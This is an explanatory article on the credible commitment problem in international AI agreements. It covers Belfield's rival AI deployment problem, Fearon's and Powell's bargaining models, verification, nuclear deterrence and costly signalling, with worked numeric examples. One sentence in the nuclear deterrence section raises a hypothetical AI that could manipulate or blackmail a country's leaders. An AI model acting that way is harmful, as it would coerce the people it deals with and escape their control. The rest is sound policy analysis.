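# The credible commitment problem in international AI agreements

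## What the problem is and why advanced AI raises it

The credible commitment problem in international AI agreements is the difficulty a state would have in persuading other states that it will keep a promise to limit what it does with very powerful AI. In international relations, a commitment problem arises when two sides would both gain from a bargain but at least one cannot convince the other that it will honour the bargain later. Ceasefires and disarmament treaties have often failed for this reason. Advanced AI raises the problem because several American companies say they want to build systems that outperform people at most or all mental work, and Patell and Guest argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) that there is some chance the United States will have such systems well before anyone else. Other governments would then want to know how the United States planned to use them, and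 would have to decide how far to believe the answer.

### The rival AI deployment problem

In 2022 Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, described what he called the "rival AI deployment problem" from the point of view of the state that is behind. This rival state has highly convincing evidence that another state, the deploying state, will probably (he put the chance above 75%) be able to deploy advanced AI within two years, and it fears for its own interests or values. Belfield uses "deploy" broadly to cover any use of the system that affects the world materially, economically or politically, and even the start of the training run that is likely to produce the system.

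The rival state can acquiesce and let the deployment happen. This carries no risk of war, but it leaves the deploying state alone to decide how much safety testing is enough and whose values the system will serve. Belfield doubted that a great power would accept this. He cited Graham Allison's count, in which 12 of 16 historical challenges to a leading power ended in war, but he also gave cases in which states tolerated a rival's gain. The Soviet leadership accepted the end of its own state between 1989 and 1991 without a major war, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it acquired the atomic bomb and later the hydrogen bomb. The nuclear case is weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because the Soviet bomb ended an American monopoly without giving Moscow one.

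The rival state can also turn to coercion, through sanctions, sabotage of data centres or, as a last resort, military strikes. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarises a forecast by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that great powers would use force to stop a rival from racing to superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field. Coercion is attractive because it does not require anyone's consent, but it can escalate into a war that neither side wanted.

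Belfield preferred an agreement before deployment, with two main clauses. The first would bar anyone from deploying a system until its developer can prove that it is aligned, meaning that it does what its designers intend. He expected broad support for this clause because hardly anyone gains from a system that runs out of control. The second would settle what the deploying state may use its AI for, which he thought would be harder. Nobody would object to drug discovery or clean energy, while almost everyone outside the state that built it would reject a system designed to spread a narrow ideology. Many other uses fall between these extremes. Research in fundamental physics could yield new energy sources or new weapons, and even preventing global catastrophes could serve as a reason to spy on other countries or interfere in their affairs. A pledge about uses would therefore be hard to define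 precisely, and the two sides could disagree in good faith about whether one of them had broken it.

He judged such an agreement the least bad option but said he did not know whether it could work. That depends on whether the deploying state can bind itself. If it cannot, a rival state that signs has in effect acquiesced, so one that refuses to acquiesce must again rely on threats.

Timing makes the commitment problem harder. States have to reach an agreement early, because a state that has already pulled ahead has little reason to bargain. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a future in which nobody makes a deal in time and the losers end up with nothing. Patell and Guest argue that reassuring a strong competitor is in the United States' own interest, because it makes war less likely, and such a war would badly damage America even if it won.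 This gives the deploying state a good reason to make a promise while its rivals can still do it serious harm. But the state would have to keep that promise after AI has made it much stronger, when this reason has weakened.

### A promise that no one can enforce

Patell and Guest define a commitment as a pledge to do or not do something in the future, and a credible commitment as one that adversaries believe the state will uphold. Game theorists use a stricter definition, in which a commitment is credible only if keeping it will be the rational choice when the time comes, so sincerity at signing is not enough. The United States has already pledged to respect other countries' sovereignty, including in the UN Charter, but a government that fears American AI would be unlikely to rely on that pledge.

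Within a country, people sign contracts with strangers because a court can enforce the contract against either party. No court or police force can do this to a great power. When a state breaks its word, the only penalties are those that other states or its own citizens are willing and able to impose. International promises survive anyway, largely because states expect to deal with each other again, and a state that cheats this year will need something from the others next year. This restrains a state only if it will keep needing things from others.

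Some people think advanced AI could end that need by giving one state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the state could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest mention wholly new kinds of weapons, devastating cyberattacks and very skilful influence operations as routes to it, and they call all of these speculative. The leading state would also have to limit the damage from nuclear retaliation to a level it was willing to bear, which would require many difficult technical conditions to hold at once. No state may ever gain such a lead, but the fear of one is enough to create a commitment problem, because rival states act on what they believe, years before anyone can find out whether they were right. A less extreme lead can also create the problem, because any large power shift, meaning a change in what each side could gain by force,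 gives the rising side a reason to reopen old bargains.

### Two reasons to doubt the pledge

A rival state may doubt a deploying state's pledge for two different reasons, which people who discuss AI agreements often confuse. It may be unable to see whether the deploying state is keeping the pledge. It may also suspect that the deploying state will later prefer to break the pledge, even if it is complying now.

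When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would consider pausing work on the most advanced AI if the risks became intolerable, he said that he did not know, because China might not pause as well. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, which reports the exchange, treats it as an example of the "assurance dilemma", an old diplomatic puzzle about how either side of a mutually beneficial deal can know that the other will keep it. Inspectors could in principle tell Washington whether China had stopped, but not whether it would still want to keep to the pause in three years' time.

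Suppose state A promises never to use its AI to look for ways of disabling state B's nuclear forces. B has inspectors in every data centre in A who can read every job that runs on every chip, and A has no secret sites. A keeps its promise for three years, while its permitted research makes it far richer and better armed. In the fourth year, a new government takes office in A and begins the forbidden work in full view of the inspectors. B knows within the hour, but if A has become strong enough, B can no longer impose any penalty that A would mind.

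In this story, perfect inspection removed all uncertainty about A's conduct but did not change what A wanted. The reverse is just as possible. A might have excellent reasons to keep its word forever, but B, with no inspectors, might still panic at a rumour of a hidden laboratory.

Patell and Guest point out that if the only problem were that states lack information, it would disappear once they knew each other's motives and capabilities. If the problem is an incentive to break the pledge, somebody has to change the deploying state's choices so that it gains nothing by cheating or can no longer cheat. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a formal model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people across the board), gives a pessimistic result for voluntary pauses because a pause leaves the payoffs unchanged. In part of the model,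 each side still does better to move first than to follow, even when it expects the race to end in a loss.

The two doubts overlap in one case. If inspectors raise the alarm while the rival state can still retaliate, the prospect of retaliation gives the deploying state a reason not to cheat. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an agreement of this type, in which states add special features to the chips in their data centres and use them to show one another that they are following the rules. The chips would not force a state to comply, so other states would have to punish a cheat through other channels, most likely by giving up their own compliance too. Whether this threat deters cheating depends on the breakout time, the interval between the start of cheating and the moment when it yields a decisive gain. A long interval lets inspection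 help deter cheating. If the interval is very short, B would know about the cheating but be unable to do anything about it, as in the story.

Patell and Guest further divide the later temptation into a power shift problem and a type shift problem. In the power shift problem, a penalty that looks severe today may look trivial to a state that AI has made many times richer. The penalty would then no longer deter that state from breaking its promise, just when the rival state needs the promise to hold. A type shift is a change in the state's intentions. Elections replace leaders, and leaders change their minds, perhaps because domination has become possible for the first time. Officials have no experience of holding so much power, so a cautious adversary may assume the worst about how they would behave. In the story above, A went through both shifts, though either alone might have been enough.

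### Preventive action and assurance

A rival state that cannot believe the pledge may decide to act while it still can. Strategists call this preventive action: force or sabotage now, to stop another state from becoming stronger later. Pre-emptive action answers an attack that seems imminent. A government that bombs an airfield because enemy aircraft are fuelling for take-off is pre-empting, whereas one that bombs a half-built reactor which might supply a weapon in five years is acting preventively. The AI case is mostly preventive, since the rival state fears what the deploying state will be able to do and may have no sign that it plans to do it. (Economists use "preemption" more loosely, for any move to get in first, and the model of the AGI race does so too.)

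Preventive action rests on a forecast of another state's future strength and intentions, so reassurance might help avert it. An assurance is a promise not to harm a state that complies. The deploying state would give one by telling rivals that it will leave them alone if they do not interfere with its AI programme. A rival that threatens sanctions must give one too, because the deploying state gains nothing by accepting limits if the sanctions will continue regardless. The deploying state's assurance is harder to believe because that state is about to gain power.

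### How far the scenario exaggerates

Belfield's scenario assumes that a single advanced system arrives suddenly, that states control it, that rival states find the prospect threatening, and that those rivals know how far the deploying state's programme has progressed. He did not think all four assumptions were likely.

A sudden arrival sharpens the problem most. Belfield found gradual progress more plausible but chose the abrupt version because it made the tensions clearer. If progress is gradual, promises do not stop mattering on a single day. The rival state can respond to each step, and both sides can make small pledges and build a track record. But gradual progress is also dangerous, because nobody can tell how far along they are. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers on competition between the United States and China,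 treats it as an open question whether the greatest risks come from this ambiguous period before AGI.

Patell and Guest think the assumption that states control AI development is less of a distortion than it seems, even though private companies lead the work in the United States. The American government already buys AI for military use from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and it may come to work more closely with such firms. Rivals may also not distinguish between the companies and the state. Chinese military researchers treated the capabilities of Google DeepMind, whose program AlphaGo played the board game Go at a superhuman level, as an extension of American state power. If anything, the assumption hides a difficulty, because a government that makes promises about AI has to be able to make its own companies keep them.

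The assumption that rivals are worried may also make the problem look worse than it will turn out to be. Almost no policymakers thought much about advanced AI when Belfield wrote. Vance's answer suggests that this has changed, but rivals may still be only somewhat worried. As Patell and Guest observe, an adversary may doubt that a decisive advantage is technically possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to destroy other states. The adversary may also expect to catch up within some years, in which case the pledge has to last only until then. A modest increase in confidence might be enough to keep an adversary with such doubts from attacking, so measures that would fail with a rival convinced of its coming ruin could succeed.

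Belfield's scenario assumes that states have good information about each other's AI projects. This makes the problem look simpler than it is, because the scenario shows the temptation to break a promise but understates the difficulty of detecting a breach. Belfield himself lists past intelligence failures. The speed of the Soviet atomic programme surprised Washington in the 1940s, the United States overestimated the Soviet missile force in the late 1950s, and Western agencies missed the Soviet biological weapons programme in the 1970s and 1980s. A state can hide an AI project among data centres that run many other things. A rival with poor information might strike at a programme that was years from success, or learn of one too late to negotiate.

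### What kind of evidence there is

No state has yet held a commanding lead in advanced AI and had to choose whether to keep a promise to its rivals, so agreements of this kind are untested. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews the many proposals made since 2023 and adds its own, a treaty requiring strict oversight of any AI development above a set amount of computing power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would halt work on superintelligence until developers can do it safely. The evidence on whether states would believe and keep such agreements is indirect. Formal models show what rational states would do under stated assumptions, and strategic analysts argue about which assumptions fit. Experiments and war games have real people make the choices, but with little at stake. The recent conduct of governments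 and AI developers is direct evidence of how they treat their promises, though they currently have much less to gain by breaking them. Historical agreements had real stakes but covered other technologies. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds grounds for "qualified optimism", because checks on the chips used for the largest AI projects would mostly raise difficulties that nuclear arms control has already overcome. Technical work on inspection is more cautious. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that more efficient algorithms, or training spread across many sites, could make checking much harder. Even if the optimists are right, inspection only addresses the fear of undetected cheating, which was not state B's concern in the example.

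## Formal models: why a coming shift in power undermines promises

The study of war has a standard explanation for the rival's fear in that example. It starts from the fact that war kills people and destroys wealth, so both sides would do better to agree on the same outcome without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why governments that know this beforehand fail to settle. He argued that it is not enough to say that one side expected to gain from the war, or that no world government was there to stop it, because neither answer explains why the two sides did not find a deal that would have given each of them more than fighting did.

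In his simplest model such a deal always exists. Two states dispute something worth 1 in total, which they can divide in any proportion. The first would win a war with probability p, and war would cost the two sides c₁ and c₂. Fighting is therefore worth p − c₁ to the first state and 1 − p − c₂ to the second, and both prefer peace whenever the first state's share lies between p − c₁ and p + c₂. With even odds and a cost of 0.1 each, the range is 0.4 to 0.6. If the first state would win nine wars in ten, the range is 0.8 to 1. Peace is therefore possible on unequal terms even when power is very unequal, so a state with much better AI than its neighbours need not end up at war with any of them.

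Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational governments might still fail to reach the deal. One is that they hide what they know. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at about even. Japan could not correct the Russian estimate, because Russia would not have believed a boast, and explaining how Japan would fight would have revealed its plan of attack. The other is the commitment problem, which can lead to war even when both sides know everything about each other.

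### The peace that the weaker side will have to accept

To isolate the commitment problem, Fearon modelled a rising state and a declining state over an endless series of periods. In each period the rising state demands a share of the disputed benefits, and the declining state either accepts or goes to war. The rising state's chance of winning a war is p₁ in the first period and a higher p₂ in every later period. The rising state would like to avoid war by promising generous terms for ever. But once its chance of winning has risen, it can demand more, and the declining state will give in because it would by then do badly in a war.

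The declining state can foresee this. The most that the rising state can offer it at the start is the whole of the first period's benefits, and if that does not make up for the poor terms to come, the declining state attacks at once. It does so when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where c is the declining state's cost of war and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that both states give to the next period compared with the present one. For states that care a good deal about the future, δ is close to 1 and the right-hand side is close to zero. They pay for the war once but live with its result indefinitely, so even a modest shift in the odds can be enough.

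The declining state in this model fights because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept later, not because it expects an attack. Each side fully understands the other's motives, and those motives never change, so the declining state does not suspect its opponent of greed or bad faith. This is the power shift problem without any type shift. A costly signal of good intentions would be useless because the declining state has no doubts about its opponent's intentions.

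Fearon illustrated the logic with July 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and Russia might have wished to promise not to endanger Austria-Hungary by pushing too hard in the Balkans. But a stronger Russia would have had good reason to break that promise, so there was no point in proposing it. Fearon did not claim that this caused the First World War. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and the fear of decline probably only made them more willing to risk war. The models therefore describe a pressure towards war that has usually led to war only in combination with other causes.

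He also saw a partial solution. A rising state may gain by giving away some of its new strength, since this removes the reason to attack it. European powers of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries did something similar when they won territory and let their rivals make compensating gains. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be sharing the technology itself, which few governments would want to do.

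Sometimes the concession itself shifts power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the refusal led to the Winter War. A state that lets a rival deploy an AI system in return for a pledge about its uses makes the same kind of concession.

### Powell's condition

In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell showed that the same mechanism explains preventive wars, wars over territory that confers power, and wars in which each side gains by striking first. In all three, bargaining fails when power shifts far enough and fast enough.

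In his general version, two sides divide a pie of size 1 in every period. B stands for the value today of all the pies together, and M₁(t) and M₂(t) for what each side could secure by fighting at time t. Side 1 is rising. To keep side 2 from attacking now, side 1 must offer it at least M₂(t). It can hand over the whole of the current pie, which is worth 1. As for the future, it cannot credibly promise any division that leaves it with less than M₁(t+1), because from the next period it could get that much by force. Its best credible offer is therefore 1 + δ(B − M₁(t+1)). If this is less than M₂(t), side 2 fights. Since 1 + δB is simply B, the condition for war becomes

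δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − (M₁(t) + M₂(t))

War follows when the shift in power over one period is larger than the saving from peace. The shift in power is how much more the rising side will be able to take by force one period from now. The saving from peace is everything there is to divide minus what the two sides could secure between them by fighting.

A simpler version applies to very patient states. If war destroys a fraction d of the prize and the rising side's chance of winning goes up by Δ, the declining side attacks when Δ(1 − d) > d. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, for example, the declining side attacks when that chance goes up by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half the prize or more, no rise is large enough, because a probability cannot go up by more than 100 percentage points. A war that is destructive enough can therefore deter a declining state from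 attacking, however much power it expects to lose, and this will matter when the deploying state already has nuclear weapons.

Both sides in Powell's analysis have complete information, so honest disclosure would not help them. He pointed out that Britain in the late 1930s became more willing to fight as it learned more about what Hitler wanted. A few days before the war, the Foreign Secretary, Lord Halifax, considered the German demand for land in the east and saw no way to accommodate it.

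### An illustrative example over ten years

Suppose a prize yields 1 a year for ten years. If two states go to war over it, each side loses 1 and the winner takes the prize for all the remaining years. The rival state would have a 50% chance of winning a war in the first year, but only a 10% chance from the second year on, after the deploying state has put its AI to use. Neither side discounts the future.

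If the rival fights now, it has an even chance of winning a prize worth 10 and loses 1 to the war, so fighting is worth 4 to it. A binding agreement to share equally would give each side 5. Without one, the most the deploying state can be relied on to give is all of the first year's benefits, worth 1. In the second year, the rival would have a 10% chance of winning the remaining nine years' benefits, worth 0.9 on average, and would still lose 1 to the war. Because fighting would then leave it worse off, it could not credibly threaten war to enforce a promise to share.

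| Outcome | Rival state | Deploying state |
|---|---|---|
| Binding equal split | 5 | 5 |
| War now | 4 | 4 |
| Rival holds off without a binding agreement | at most 1 | at least 9 |

The rival therefore fights, although both sides would be better off with the equal split. Even if the deploying state sincerely wants that split, it gains nothing by saying so.

Peace holds only if the rival's later chance of winning, q, is at least four-ninths, or about 44%. Waiting gives the rival 1 in the first year and then 9q − 1, which is what it could get by fighting in the second. The total, 9q, must be at least 4. A fall from 50% to 40% would therefore be too large for peace to hold.

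The 44% threshold assumes, as Fearon did, that the rising state always pushes its rival down to the least it will accept. Powell's condition instead uses the most the rising state can credibly offer. The deploying state could secure 7.1 by fighting in the second year (90% of nine, less 1), so it can credibly leave the rival the other 1.9. Adding the rival's first-year share brings its total to 2.9, which is still less than 4. Under Powell's condition, peace requires the rival's later chance of winning to be at least 22%. If that chance is between 22% and 44%, the outcome depends on how hard the deploying state is expected to bargain.

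The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. If the rival's chance of winning instead falls by five points a year, from 50% in the first year to 5% in the tenth, fighting in the second year is worth 3.05 to it. That is only 0.95 less than fighting in the first, and the deploying state can compensate it for that loss from the first year's prize. The same is true in every later year. The rival ends up weaker than it did after the sudden drop, yet it never has a reason to fight. Belfield's choice to model deployment as abrupt therefore strongly affects the result.

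The cost of war also matters. If war would cost each side 4 rather than 1, fighting now would be worth only 1 to the rival, which would do just as well by taking the first year's prize and giving up the rest.

### When a state chooses to become stronger

In both models the shift in power happens without any state choosing it, as it might through faster economic growth. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, objected that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments, which a state decides to make. If its adversaries can observe the decision perfectly, their threat of preventive war deters the state from investing, and there is no war. If the investment can escape notice, the state may be tempted to arm before its adversaries can stop it. They know this, so they may strike without conclusive evidence that it is arming.

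The ten-year example can show both results if we also assume that two states with even odds split the prize equally. If the rival can watch the AI project from the beginning, it will attack as soon as work starts, and the deploying state will get 4. Without the project, the deploying state would keep the equal split and get 5, so it does not build.

If the rival cannot see the project, a state that builds in secret gets half of the first year and all of the next nine, or 9.5 in total, which is a strong temptation. The rival has to guess whether a project exists. Attacking is worth 4 to it, while waiting is worth 5 if there is no project and 0.5 if there is one. It should therefore attack if it puts the chance of a secret project above about 22% (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence). If it correctly estimates the chance at 25%, it attacks, and in three cases out of four it attacks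 a state that was building nothing. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 is the best-known case of force against a weapons programme that turned out not to exist.

Debs and Monteiro's finding gives inspection a role in a pledge about AI. In their model, inspection can prevent war by making the threat of attack effective, provided that the breakout time is long enough. In Fearon's and Powell's models it cannot, because power shifts whether or not anyone is watching.

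A state probably has only partial control over how much AI shifts power in its favor. It can decide whether to start a military AI project, but much of the power may come from commercial systems that it would build anyway, and a threat to go to war over a rival's economic growth is hard to believe. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of the RAND collection, also point out that civilian and military AI often work in exactly the same way, so monitors could distinguish them only by looking deep into a state's military and economic secrets.

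The race gives states further reasons to hide their work. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that, to win a race to superintelligence, the United States would have to mislead its adversaries about its progress. It would also have to concentrate the work under tight security, which would leave the project more exposed to a single military attack. A secret project that one strike could destroy is close to the worst case in Debs and Monteiro's model, since the rival has reason to suspect the project exists and a good chance of destroying it.

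Outsiders may know little about whether China is pursuing AGI. According to *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, the prevailing expert view is that it is not. One of the researchers it cites, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, found little evidence of a top-down Chinese effort but acknowledged that he could not see into the country's defence sector. An American official who read this research could reasonably put the chance of a hidden programme well above zero.

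Uncertainty about how far power will shift can make war less likely. The standard models assume that states know the size of the coming shift, whereas *Peaceful Uncertainty* has them estimate it from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars under this assumption, but fewer than the older models predict. Similarly, in the example, a rival that sees the project clearly but thinks there is only a 10% chance that AI will change the military balance expects 4.55 from waiting and does not attack. The risk of war over AI therefore depends heavily on whether a rival doubts that the project exists or doubts what it could achieve.

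### Could AI shift power this far?

The fall from 50% to 10% is an assumption. Many specialists in nuclear strategy think it is far too pessimistic for a state with nuclear weapons, but other people expect something worse. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks that if AI progress becomes explosive, a lead of only months could be decisive, even against nuclear deterrents.

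Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang are more guarded in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which separates two possible outcomes. Under "subnuclear dominance", one state could subdue its adversaries with weapons such as a cyberweapon that destroys critical infrastructure, but the adversaries would keep their nuclear deterrent. Under a "strategic monopoly", the deterrent would also fail and the leading state could do as it liked. Jim Mitre of RAND testified to the Senate that AGI might suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon" (The Washington Times, 2025).

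Thirty years after his article, Fearon concluded in the RAND collection that AGI is unlikely to overturn nuclear deterrence. His argument concerns what determines the odds of winning a war, which are central to the models. Before nuclear weapons, a state's ability to resist invasion depended on the size of its forces, and therefore on its population and economy. Nuclear weapons broke this link by letting a state devastate an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, yet is quite safe from invasion. However rich AI made the state deploying it, the extra wealth would not enable that state to conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

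He describes conflicts between nuclear powers as more like auctions than wrestling matches. The side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear escalation wins, and that is often the side that cares more about the issue. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, make the same argument in an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. They note that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States has limited leverage over Russia on matters that Russia regards as vital.

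To escape this situation, a state would have to remove its rival's ability to retaliate after a first strike. Winter-Levy and Lalwani list three ways: destroy all the rival's weapons in one attack, disable the networks its leaders use to send orders to their forces, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the rival launches.

A single disarming attack would have to destroy the enemy's submarines, which are the hardest weapons to find. They move quietly through tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and water blocks radar almost completely. AI might be able to track them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors, satellites and underwater drones into a continuous picture. Winter-Levy doubts that this would be enough. Covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, some of them in waters the enemy controls, and the enemy could jam the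 sensors or play recordings of submarines as decoys. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed even one would probably gain nothing worthwhile. He concedes that the United States tracked Soviet submarines rather well between the 1960s and the 1980s, helped by the narrow passages they had to use to reach the open sea. Temporary windows of vulnerability are therefore possible.

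Fearon adds that nobody could rehearse such an attack. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right at once, and without a realistic test, even a very capable AI would struggle to estimate the chance of success. A cyberattack on the command networks would have only a temporary effect unless bombs or a change of government followed, and states can disconnect those networks from outside systems more thoroughly than they do now. If missile defences improved, a threatened state could smuggle small nuclear devices into the enemy's territory or hide them on the seabed. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defence.

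These arguments are strongest against the claim that AI would make a first strike reliable, but they weaken if AI advances too quickly for the threatened state to respond, because decoys, better-protected networks and smuggled weapons all take time to prepare. Lalwani accepts that a very fast takeoff could change the calculation. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large enough lead could upset mutual deterrence. A leading state might also combine the three methods. If a strike destroyed most of the arsenal and defences stopped the rest, neither would have to be perfect. Fearon offers no remedy for an AI that could manipulate or blackmail a country's leaders, though he thinks the country might then have bigger worries than nuclear weapons. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*,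 sees a good deal of hype in technologists' claims and cites Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang as an example. No one has evidence about systems that do not yet exist, but the sceptics can identify many obstacles that an attacker would have to overcome.

If the sceptics are right, a nuclear-armed rival can always keep part of the prize. In the ten-year example, suppose that its arsenal guarantees it a third of the prize in each year after deployment, whatever the other side's AI can do. Those nine years are worth 3 and the first year adds 1, for a total of 4, which matches what it would get by fighting. The rival could therefore lose much of its influence without having a reason to go to war. A state without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally has no such guarantee.

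### Why a mistaken belief may be enough

In the ten-year example, the rival attacks if it thinks the chance that its odds are about to collapse is above 22%, even if the collapse is technically impossible. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. Mitre and his fellow editors conclude that fear of a disarming strike could provoke preventive action even if such a strike is impossible. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise says the danger begins when the United States or China thinks the other is on the verge of superintelligence.

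A state's doubts about its own AI system do little to reassure its rival. Lalwani asks what an American president would do if an AI system reported, with complete certainty, the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons. The president would probably hesitate, since he could not check the report and a mistake would be catastrophic. But China could not observe his hesitation and would have to plan for a president who trusted the system.

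A state's fear of losing its nuclear arsenal also creates a risk of pre-emption. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how nuclear powers that expect to lose their weapons in a surprise attack would move towards hair-trigger alert and take increasingly ambiguous warnings seriously. According to Winter-Levy and Lalwani, whose article is summarised in Fakti's *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), a state that thinks AI could break into its command systems may remove some of the steps between a warning and a launch.

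Fearon compared this situation to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. In his model, no peaceful division is stable if striking first instead of second raises a state's chance of victory by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. The prospect of future dealings ordinarily sustains international promises, but it does not help here because a gunslinger who trusts the wrong person once is killed. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages had often been so large, even in 1914, and thought they mostly made other disputes harder to settle.

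The commentary that LawAI published on the AGI race argues that either nuclear deterrence survives AGI, in which case the winner of the race will not rule the world, or AGI threatens deterrence, in which case states will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate. A government that does not know which is true may take those risks anyway.

Nuclear weapons restrain the rival too, because they make a preventive war against the deploying state extremely damaging to it. If war would subtract 3 from the rival's payoff in the ten-year example instead of 1, the rival would have to be about 67% sure of the coming collapse before it attacked. But sabotage that subtracted only 0.5, kept the odds even and provoked no retaliation would be worthwhile if the rival were just 11% sure.

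## Formal models: how a deploying state could make its pledge believed

In Fearon's and Powell's models, the declining state already knows what its opponent wants, so reassurance cannot help. A rival facing a state with advanced AI would know less. Some governments would end an enemy's independence if they had the power and others would not, but the rival might be unable to tell them apart beforehand. Patell and Guest use a game to model this uncertainty and find out which promises a rival could reasonably believe. They study "restraint", meaning that the United States would choose not to threaten other states' survival even if AI had made this easy. This differs from keeping the great powers' AI capabilities in balance, or from not building such systems at all.

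### The game

The deploying state is either restrained or aggressive. It knows which it is, but the rival knows only the odds. The deploying state moves first and chooses how costly a signal to send. A costly signal is an act or promise that conveys the state's intentions because it costs something. The rival sees the signal and then attacks or waits. An attack ends the game. If the rival waits, the deploying state gains a decisive strategic advantage and either exploits it at the expense of the rival's sovereignty or leaves the rival alone.

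In the simplest version, the deploying state suffers a penalty, m, only if it exploits its advantage. Peace gives both sides a payoff of zero. Each side loses c in a war, and the rival loses L, which is more than c, if it is exploited. An aggressive state gains G from exploitation before the penalty, and a restrained state gains nothing. The figures below use illustrative values of 20 for c, 100 for L and 50 for G.

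| What happens | Restrained deploying state | Aggressive deploying state | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival attacks | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Rival waits, deploying state holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rival waits, deploying state exploits | −m | 50 − m | −100 |

With no penalty, an aggressive state is certain to exploit its advantage. Its rival can attack and lose 20 for sure, or wait and risk losing 100. The rival waits only if it puts the chance of exploitation at 20% or less. In general, it waits if that chance is no higher than c/L, where c is its loss from attacking and L is its loss if exploited.

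A penalty of 10 changes nothing, because an aggressive state still comes out 40 ahead by exploiting. A penalty of 50 cancels the whole gain, and the rival can then wait whichever kind of state it faces. (At exactly 50 an aggressive state has no preference either way. The model counts a tie as restraint, so a real penalty would have to be somewhat larger.)

### Why an aggressive state copies the signal

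In the basic game, the signal cannot separate the two kinds of state, with restrained states sending it and aggressive ones not. If only restrained states accepted the penalty, the rival would trust every state that accepted and attack every state that refused. An aggressive state that refused would lose 20. If it accepted, the rival would not attack, and the state could then exploit or hold back, whichever was better for it, and get at least zero. It would therefore accept too, so the rival could not tell from acceptance which kind of state it faced.

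A large enough penalty can reassure the rival without revealing which kind of state it faces. When the penalty is 50, both kinds of state accept it and keep the pledge. The rival does not need to know whether American leaders mean well if it can see that they would lose by breaking their word. When the penalty is 10, both kinds still accept it, but their acceptance does not change the rival's estimate of the chance of restraint. If that estimate was 70% beforehand, it is still 70%, and the rival attacks.

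The game does not specify who would penalize a state that has just become dominant, which is the hardest part of the problem in practice.

### Four kinds of cost

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) sorted costly signals into four kinds, according to when the state bears the cost and whether the amount depends on what it does later. Fearon had described two of them in 1997. Quek was writing about threats, where a state wants to show that it will fight. Patell and Guest use the scheme to ask whether the same costs can show that a state will hold back.

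A state ties its hands when it arranges to suffer a loss later only if it breaks its word. The usual example is a public promise, since leaders who break one may lose the trust of voters and foreign governments. Political scientists call such losses audience costs. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment suggesting that audience costs can make assurances believable, but they doubt that the costs would be large enough here. Voters may not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seems to benefit, and a dominant state may no longer need the goodwill of foreign governments. Breaking the promise would still bring some loss, because a country might prefer being a rich and admired leader to being a hated tyrant, but Patell and Guest do not think this would be enough by itself.

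The state pays sunk costs at once, whatever it does afterwards. Mobilising troops is the standard example for threats, although it is never purely a sunk cost because it also improves the state's chances in a war. For a promise of restraint, the equivalent might be a large research programme to make AI systems respect other countries' sovereignty. In the example, a restrained state would spend up to 20 on such a programme, because that is what it would lose in a war. An aggressive state would spend up to 70, because avoiding the war saves it 20 and also gives it the chance to gain 50. Any sum large enough to deter the aggressive state is therefore far more than the restrained state would spend.

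This assumes that war would hurt both kinds of state equally. If a restrained state would suffer more than 70 from a war, perhaps because its leaders cared more about the dead, it could outbid an aggressive one and prove its intentions. A difference that large seems unlikely, and a rival would have no way to measure it.

Installment costs, like sunk costs, must be paid whatever the state does, but they fall due later. Quek gives the example of an American nuclear base in an allied country. Building the base is a sunk cost, and running it, which he estimates at about $260 million a year for a NATO base, is an installment cost. Installment costs fail as a sign of restraint for the same reason as sunk costs. Quek adds that if a state can stop paying, the installments are themselves a promise that something else must enforce. This problem applies to a dominant state, which could stop paying at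 any time.

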